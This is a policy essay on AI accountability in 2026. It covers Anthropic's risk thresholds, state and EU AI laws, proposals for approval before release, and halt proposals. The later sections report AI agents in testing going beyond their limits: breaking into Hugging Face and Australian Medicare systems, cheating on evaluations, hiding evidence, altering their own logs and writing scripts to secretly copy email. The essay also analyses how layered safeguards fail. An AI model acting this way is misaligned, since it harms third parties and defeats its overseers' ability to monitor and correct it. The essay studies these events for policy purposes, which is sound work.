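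The Critical rating therefore restricted who could use Astra's most dangerous abilities, but did not keep the model off the market. If the restrictions work, they are a reasonable way to prevent customers from misusing it. They do less about the dangers of having such a model at all, such as theft or an accident inside the company. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and OpenAI then paused some of its training. OpenAI also wrote the standard Astra had to meet and decided that the model met it.

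### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November 2026

Anthropic kept one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It applies when AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would and automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amendment to the prospectus for the company's share sale, but found no separate notice in its newsroom or on its policy page.

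METR, an outside examiner that had seen the full version of the August risk report, could not settle when Anthropic had crossed the line. It calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have reached a factor of 2 by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. Readers could not check METR's work, because Anthropic had removed some of its forecasts from the published material. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

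Under the current policy, once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it must keep thorough records of its AI development and use AI to search them for threats. It must also pursue ambitious security research, examine its models' behaviour, and report the results for outside review, but it does not have to stop. The announcement fits Williams and Freund's suspicion that a company admits to crossing a threshold more readily when the consequences are less serious. It may also matter that Anthropic made the announcement in a prospectus. American securities law punishes companies that mislead investors in one, so Anthropic was answerable to an authority it could not overrule.

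No comparable forum protected the 2023 promise. Anthropic's board and trust received information and could ask questions, but the board could also remove the promise. The public could only withdraw its trust. California now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, but this is tiny compared with the gains from continuing, and the developer writes the framework. Anthropic complies with such laws through a separate document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who complained that this document contained nothing binding about models used inside the company. Amodei answered with a list of Anthropic's responsible decisions, such as delaying its Mythos model, and Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a good deal by making them.

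The promise was still useful because it led Anthropic to build safeguards that it might otherwise have put off, and gave other companies and lawmakers a model to copy. But Anthropic kept the promise only while the safeguards were practical. It withdrew the promise before reaching the levels where it expected that it could not put them in place, which were the levels where a promise to stop mattered most.

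An outside body with power over Anthropic alone could have enforced the pause, but Anthropic's rivals would have carried on. Williams and Freund therefore argued that Anthropic, by its own reasoning, should press harder for regulation that covers every leading developer. In November 2026, Amodei asked for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also described a voluntary delay to Anthropic's next model, but still rejected a general pause.

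## Laws that require disclosure and outside audits

Anthropic could withdraw its own promise, but a company cannot dismiss an outside body that the law requires it to answer to. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws requiring developers of the largest AI models to disclose how they manage risk, and Illinois will also require annual outside audits. None of the state laws lets an official stop a company from training or releasing a model.

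### Disclosure in California

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits, build a way to shut down their models, and accept clearer liability for harm. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he objected because the bill based strict standards on a model's size without enough regard to where people used the model. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

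SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its most demanding requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They must also update the framework every year, publish a report on each new frontier model, send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect employees who report dangers.

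Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to only those that caused harm. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), campaigners want to lower the high reporting threshold to cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

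If a company's framework calls for a test before release and the company skips it, the attorney general can sue. But the company may change the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, and still comply.

### New York, Illinois and the choice of auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not include this ban.

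*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets standards for the auditors' competence and independence and for publishing their reports. Companies must also let employees report dangers anonymously, update those employees every month, and send their directors a summary every quarter.

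The Illinois auditors check whether a developer has complied, which is a narrower question than whether its model is safe. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its framework even if the tests were too easy. Compliance audits would still catch some failures, such as Anthropic's late round of testing, which became public only because Anthropic reported it.

The three states have disproportionate influence. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), called the states' laws "essentially a national framework". A company that writes a framework for California can use most of it in the other two states.

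California passed two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors instead of developers. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may check whether an AI system complies with state law. As Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, these auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. They also may not assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous twelve months. An auditor with proven expertise in AI risk can apply for the higher status of independent verification organisation.

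No developer has to hire either kind of auditor. Developers have an incentive to do so because an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm that a model caused. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

These rules make the audit-washing that Kun described harder, but they still let a company choose and pay its own auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel advising Newsom recommended in November 2026 that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

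The panel's other proposals would go beyond disclosure. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research. All of these proposals would have to pass the legislature, which was due to return on 7 December.

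### The European rules

The EU AI Act covers every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Each must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Gebru and her co-authors had asked for this kind of training data disclosure in 2023.

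Companies have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must notify the European Commission, test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

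The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission therefore has much more power to hold companies accountable than any of the state agencies. But a company does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission may learn of a danger only after customers have the model.

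A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to proceed with a model unless they judge the systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The company judges the risks first, as Anthropic did under its own policy, but a regulator can now challenge that judgement.

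| Law | Who it covers | What they must disclose | Who checks | Largest sanction | Power to halt training or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers training models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Safety framework, model reports, summaries of internal risks, critical incidents | State officials | $1 million per violation | None |
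| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors of AI systems | Their qualifications and methods | A state agency | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
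| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Safety framework, incidents, audit reports | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Fines, higher for repeat violations | None |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documents, summary of training data, serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market |

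### Fines and the gain from an early release

A company with $60 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to 3 per cent of that, or $1.8 billion, in Europe, but at most $1 million in California, which is about nine minutes of its revenue. The alternative European maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Suppose that a new model would raise the company's revenue by a fifth, or $1 billion a month, and that half of this would be profit. If the company broke the rules to release the model early, it would need a head start of 3.6 months to earn back the largest European fine. But if it thought it had only a one in four chance of paying the fine, its expected loss would be $450 million, and a head start of four weeks would cover that. California's fine is too small to deter the company from releasing the model even a day early.

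The company could lose much more if the Commission used its power to withdraw a model. If the company made a fifth of its sales in Europe, losing that market would cost it $1 billion in revenue every month, so two months would cost it more revenue than the largest fine. The order would also last until the company fixed the problem, while it could treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

### The White House accord

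On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the Associated Press reported that it is voluntary.

The accord could produce two of the three parts of accountability that Bovens described. An auditor would gather information, and a board committee could discuss it with managers. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor or leaves the accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, which gives public promises a little legal weight, but it cannot act against a company that openly abandons its promises. The Illinois law requires less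 than the accord in some respects, but developers cannot opt out of it.

### Congress and the state laws

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no comparable federal law. The leading bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that an earlier draft required audits every six months and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

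That draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. When federal law displaces state law, it is called pre-emption. The Senate had rejected a ten-year version by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and a later attempt to add pre-emption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

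Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies and help China. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The supporters' concern is reasonable for rules on children's safety or privacy, which already conflict in places. It is weaker for frontier models, because DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found the three state laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement.

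The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission later proposed a statement that some of those laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Political pressure has worked better. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia's bill to require safety plans and incident reports died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter.

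Pre-emption became less likely after Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Trahan then proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler, speaking at a public debate on 1 December, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

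Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a dangerous incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The model in the earlier example makes about $16 million a day in profit, so only the larger fine would make defiance unprofitable. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not apply to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

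### Amodei's case for blocking releases

Dario Amodei had supported the disclosure laws in all three states, but in June 2026 he argued in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that they were no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which need approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before they can carry passengers.

His argument depends on how much governments know about the danger. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was unclear which risks would appear and how to test for them, so strict rules would probably have produced paperwork while missing the real hazards. Disclosure let governments gather evidence first. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities threatened banks and public infrastructure, now provided that evidence. Laws can take years to pass, so waiting for equally clear evidence of the next danger might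 leave governments no time to respond.

Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified outsider would test every model above a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. A public agency could run the tests, or the government could license private organisations to do it. He added that stricter measures might be necessary if AI became more like nuclear material than aircraft.

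His evidence was strongest for cyberattacks, where victims can often repair the damage. He wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. A check before release matters most for these two dangers, but his case for it there depends on a forecast. Even so, a government that insisted on the same standard of evidence for an engineered disease would have to wait for something close to an outbreak.

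### Objections to prior approval

Critics suspect that large companies want strict rules because small rivals cannot afford them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's essay would renew accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. If testing cost $20 million per model, it would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $2 billion training run but 20 per cent to that of a $100 million one. Amodei's threshold would exempt companies training small models, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders. A government could reduce the large companies' advantage by paying for the tests or charging in proportion to the size of the training run.

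Companies could also gain influence over the people who test their models. The FAA, which Amodei takes as his model, relied heavily on Boeing's own staff when it certified the 737 MAX in 2017. Only after two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, did the agency ground the 737 MAX in the United States, for twenty months. A disclosure law would not have allowed it to do that. The power to reverse an approval was valuable even though the first check had failed.

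Politicians might also abuse the power, for example by blocking a model because its maker had criticised the president, or approving one because its maker had donated money. Amodei would limit the power to his four risks and protect companies against arbitrary decisions, but did not specify how. A right of appeal to a court would help, provided the court could decide quickly.

A regulator also needs to know what to measure. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, said at the December debate that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure and against what standard. Butler questioned whether existing federal agencies had the necessary expertise. Amodei acknowledges part of the problem. Anthropic found that rigid requirements could take up most of its effort while missing some of the largest risks. Letting an agency update its tests would fix this, but would also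 give officials more of the discretion that critics fear.

How much a regulator's competence matters depends on the size of the disaster it is trying to prevent. Suppose that one new model in 100 would cause a disaster if released, and that a regulator's tests block 90 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones. For every 100 models, it would block an average of about five safe ones and 0.9 dangerous ones. If each mistaken block costs the public $3 billion in lost benefits, the mistakes cost about $15 billion. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the testing is worthwhile only if a disaster would do more than $16.5 billion in damage. If the regulator wrongly blocked only 1 per cent of safe models, that threshold would fall to $3.3 billion.

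Prior approval is therefore a good way to prevent an engineered pandemic, even if the regulator is imperfect, but a poor way to prevent a $1 billion cyberattack, which liability and disclosure could address. This supports limiting prior approval to Amodei's short list of risks, rather than adopting the broad licensing that many of his critics oppose.

People who worry about lost innovation point out that nobody sees the products that rules prevent. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reported a warning from Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, that conflicting state laws could disrupt AI at a critical time. Amodei makes a similar complaint about medicine. He says approval typically takes seven or eight years and asks regulators to speed it up. An AI regulator could become just as slow, since officials usually face more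 blame for allowing a disaster than for delaying a benefit. A legal deadline for each decision would limit the delay but also pressure testers to approve models they did not yet understand.

Requiring approval before release also does not cover a model while it is used only inside the company. Aircraft makers test prototypes without passengers, but an AI agent with internet access can reach other people's computers during a test.

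## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. A research prototype carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI had never released it, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have covered it. OpenAI was slow to recognise what had happened, and in a second case, involving Australia's national health insurance system, it was slow to warn the victim.

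### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI received its first warning about eight weeks before it understood the problem. In late May, one of its teams noticed that models in testing were reaching the internet without permission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers understood the wider significance of what they had seen in May only after an audit in July.

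The worst of the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruders and said so publicly on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack. It learned who was responsible roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

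Hugging Face published its own account on 29 July. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August and conceded in it that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents behaved. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, published a brief on the incident.

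### The Medicare breach

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its training after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

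The government had therefore gone twelve weeks without knowing of the breach, and OpenAI had known for between ten and forty days. New York's new law, by comparison, will give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident to the state. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach only in late September, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that point to delays within the government too.

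On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone, but had since learned that it was better to give partial information early. OpenAI said the model had not accessed personal health records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not voluntarily reported it by email.

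### Who could make OpenAI answer

After the break-in, several bodies could demand information from OpenAI, question it or impose a sanction, but few could do all three.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and let them talk to staff. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR made clear beforehand that this would not be a full inquiry into the causes. The warnings of May and June fell outside that period, so the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

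Fifteen Republican state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that it might have broken state and federal law, and told it to preserve its records. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, they also asked OpenAI to protect any employee who reported wrongdoing, and to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. OpenAI was free to refuse the request to stop.

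On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI for documents and records about the intrusion. The demands included details of the employees who had trained the model and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and the deadline was 14 September. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026) explains that the inquiry concerns the state's consumer protection laws, including its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Such laws fit the case awkwardly, because the harm came from an internal test rather than from anything OpenAI had sold or advertised.

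In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, but the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, as Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*.

European regulators have stronger powers but may be unable to use them here. The Next Web points out that the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI's prototype was not.

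| Forum | Could it demand information? | Could it question OpenAI? | Could it impose a sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Only through a lawsuit | Yes, informally | Only through a lawsuit |
| METR and Redwood | No, OpenAI chose what to supply | Yes, on the agreed events | No, beyond bad publicity |
| Alabama's attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Yes | Yes, by taking the company to court |
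| EU AI Office | Doubtful for an unreleased model | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| UN scientific panel | No | Only in public | No |
| Australian parliamentary committee | In practice, from willing witnesses | Yes, at a hearing | No, but Parliament can change the law |

The Australian committee had little power over OpenAI, an American company. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon instead. The government has more power than the committee, and is considering whether the breach violated Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

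### What the companies stopped

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, the part that prepares them for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for results that score well. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic also stopped some work after finding accidents of its own. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of its evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier reinforcement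 learning for several weeks.

A reviewer who read a random 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of finding any of the four incidents, if each appeared in only one transcript. Companies therefore need to search all their records by machine. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said its own search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

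OpenAI's second pause covered more of its work. On 20 September, one of its research models gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. The company contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models, along with other work in which they could use tools. During the pause, it used teams of agents to find weaknesses in its defences and fixed them. It restarted training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public did not learn of the restart until 23 October.

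OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Restricting who could use it, as OpenAI had done with GPT-6 Astra, would not have fixed the model's own behaviour.

The companies made all these decisions themselves. The attorneys general had asked OpenAI for a conditional pause, like the one participants in the September 2023 forum debate had proposed, in which it would stop its tests until it could show control. OpenAI's September pause had the same form, since an accident started it and repairs ended it, but OpenAI had not set the terms in advance and decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in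 OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These pauses show that a company will stop some work while its rivals carry on, but not that it would do so for long or for other people's benefit. A company loses little of its lead in an 11-day pause. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop, because the agents had broken into its own systems as well as Hugging Face's, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In September the heads of several laboratories called for slower progress across the industry, which would require a much larger sacrifice from them. OpenAI did make one larger sacrifice when it put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it worked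 on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### Whether better safeguards would have been enough

One reading of the break-in is that OpenAI neglected ordinary precautions. Its staff saw warnings in May and June and let the work continue, and its monitoring did not detect the attack until days after it ended. The models also lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. One expert told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's arrangements. On this view, the remedy is to isolate test systems properly, keep good logs, act on alerts and tell victims quickly.

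The Brandt School's *The AI Agent that Escaped the Sandbox* recommends that regulators set minimum standards for isolating AI systems during tests, much as building codes require fire doors no matter how careful the occupants are. Such standards would make OpenAI accountable for its precautions and would slow its training only if it failed an inspection.

The limited damage supports this reading. Hugging Face said the intruder had obtained several credentials and some internal datasets, but it found no evidence of changes to its public models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) adds that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, so the company still controlled the machines they ran on. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that AI had not become too capable for people to control (*As AI agents act in unexpected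 ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*). He also suspected companies of exaggerating such incidents to advertise their products' abilities.

The UN panel accepted that neglected security was the immediate lesson, but considered the risk of losing control of AI more serious. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It warned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The panel concluded that stopping the July incident gives no assurance that people could stop more capable agents.

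The panel's argument depends on the difference between incompetence and misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal its users did not intend. A system that gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge improves as it becomes more capable. A misaligned system becomes more effective at pursuing the wrong goal, according to passages of the brief that Common Dreams quotes in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, which nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI had accidentally encouraged this kind of behaviour by sometimes rewarding agents during training for exploiting flaws in their test environment.

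Misalignment also weakens the safeguards the first reading relies on. METR and Redwood found that the agents had put a good deal of work into altering the records of their own actions, so investigators cannot assume a log is accurate. The brief identified failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response in a single incident, and cited this as a reason to combine several layers of protection.

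The layers help much more if they fail independently. Suppose a system has four safeguards, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if an agent that gets past the first has a 90 per cent chance of getting past each of the others, all four fail about once in 14 attempts (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07). The panel is concerned that agents will learn to understand their safeguards and plan around them, which would make the failures much less independent.

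OpenAI's carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, because similar incidents happened elsewhere. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised actions against real people or projects in 10 of 122 test runs, though it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. None of these tests measured how often ordinary products take unauthorised actions.

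The September incident supports both readings. Its cause was a configuration error, which is an ordinary security fault, but it happened only weeks after OpenAI had tightened its controls. OpenAI's later search for weaknesses found further ways for agents to escape. The company said agents could not trivially use any of them to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence about the models OpenAI had in October, but it leaves open the panel's question about more capable ones.

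Better precautions would probably have stopped the July break-in, or at least shortened it. But the panel is right that this is little reassurance about later models. Its claim is also modest. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, according to its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, and it offered options instead of recommendations. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can accept the whole brief and still oppose a pause.

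The brief undermines the idea that a company can fix its faults once and then train larger models at full speed. The company would have to test its safeguards again for each more capable model, and hold the model back if the safeguards failed.

Better reporting would help whichever reading is right. The panel noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. On 16 October three American agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which highly capable AI agents significantly exceed their limits without anyone instructing them to. The Eurasia Review article argues that companies should also report near misses in a common format, so others can compare them.

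OpenAI disclosed one such near miss on 18 November. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI thought that training its models to resist malicious instructions might have caused this. Other developers could look for the same behaviour, but without a known cause nobody could be sure of preventing it in the next model.

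## Proposals to halt training by treaty and by chip design

Some researchers think developers should not build certain AI systems yet, because no one could be held to account if those systems went badly wrong. They want governments to halt the training of more capable models worldwide, for years or even decades. Since 2025, three groups have described how to enforce such a halt by controlling the specialised chips that training requires.

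### Why accountability might come too late

The argument has three premises:

- Accountability works after the event, and only if a forum is still able to act.
- A superintelligence that pursued its own goals could leave no such forum, by killing people or by permanently taking control from them.
- Nobody can yet show that a superintelligence built with current methods would not do so.

Supporters conclude that developers should wait until someone can show it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) defend the second and third premises in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. They point out that programmers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, so nobody can look up why it made a choice or edit it to give it a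 particular goal. Developers still can't reliably stop models from cheating on tasks. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

A proposed ban on developing superintelligence drew wide public support in October 2025. The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* called for the ban to last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supported building it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories,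 including five Nobel laureates.

One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the new statement called for a global ban, whereas the 2023 letter had called for a temporary pause. Unlike the letter, the statement set conditions for ending the halt, but it did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed or how governments would enforce the ban.

The last step in the argument is the weakest. Governments allow most new technologies even though nobody can prove they are safe. Waiting for proof makes sense only if the danger is large enough to justify losing the benefits in the meantime, and estimates of the danger vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI could outperform people at every task. They argue that nobody would accept a 10 per cent chance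 of extinction from a nuclear plant, which is true, but they acknowledge that they do not fully defend their view that developers are failing to solve the problem.

Proof may also be hard to get without building more capable systems, as Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 forum debate. Researchers could keep studying existing models during a halt, but success with those would prove little if the hardest problems appear only in much stronger models. A stronger case for a halt therefore also makes it harder to say what would justify ending it.

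### Three designs

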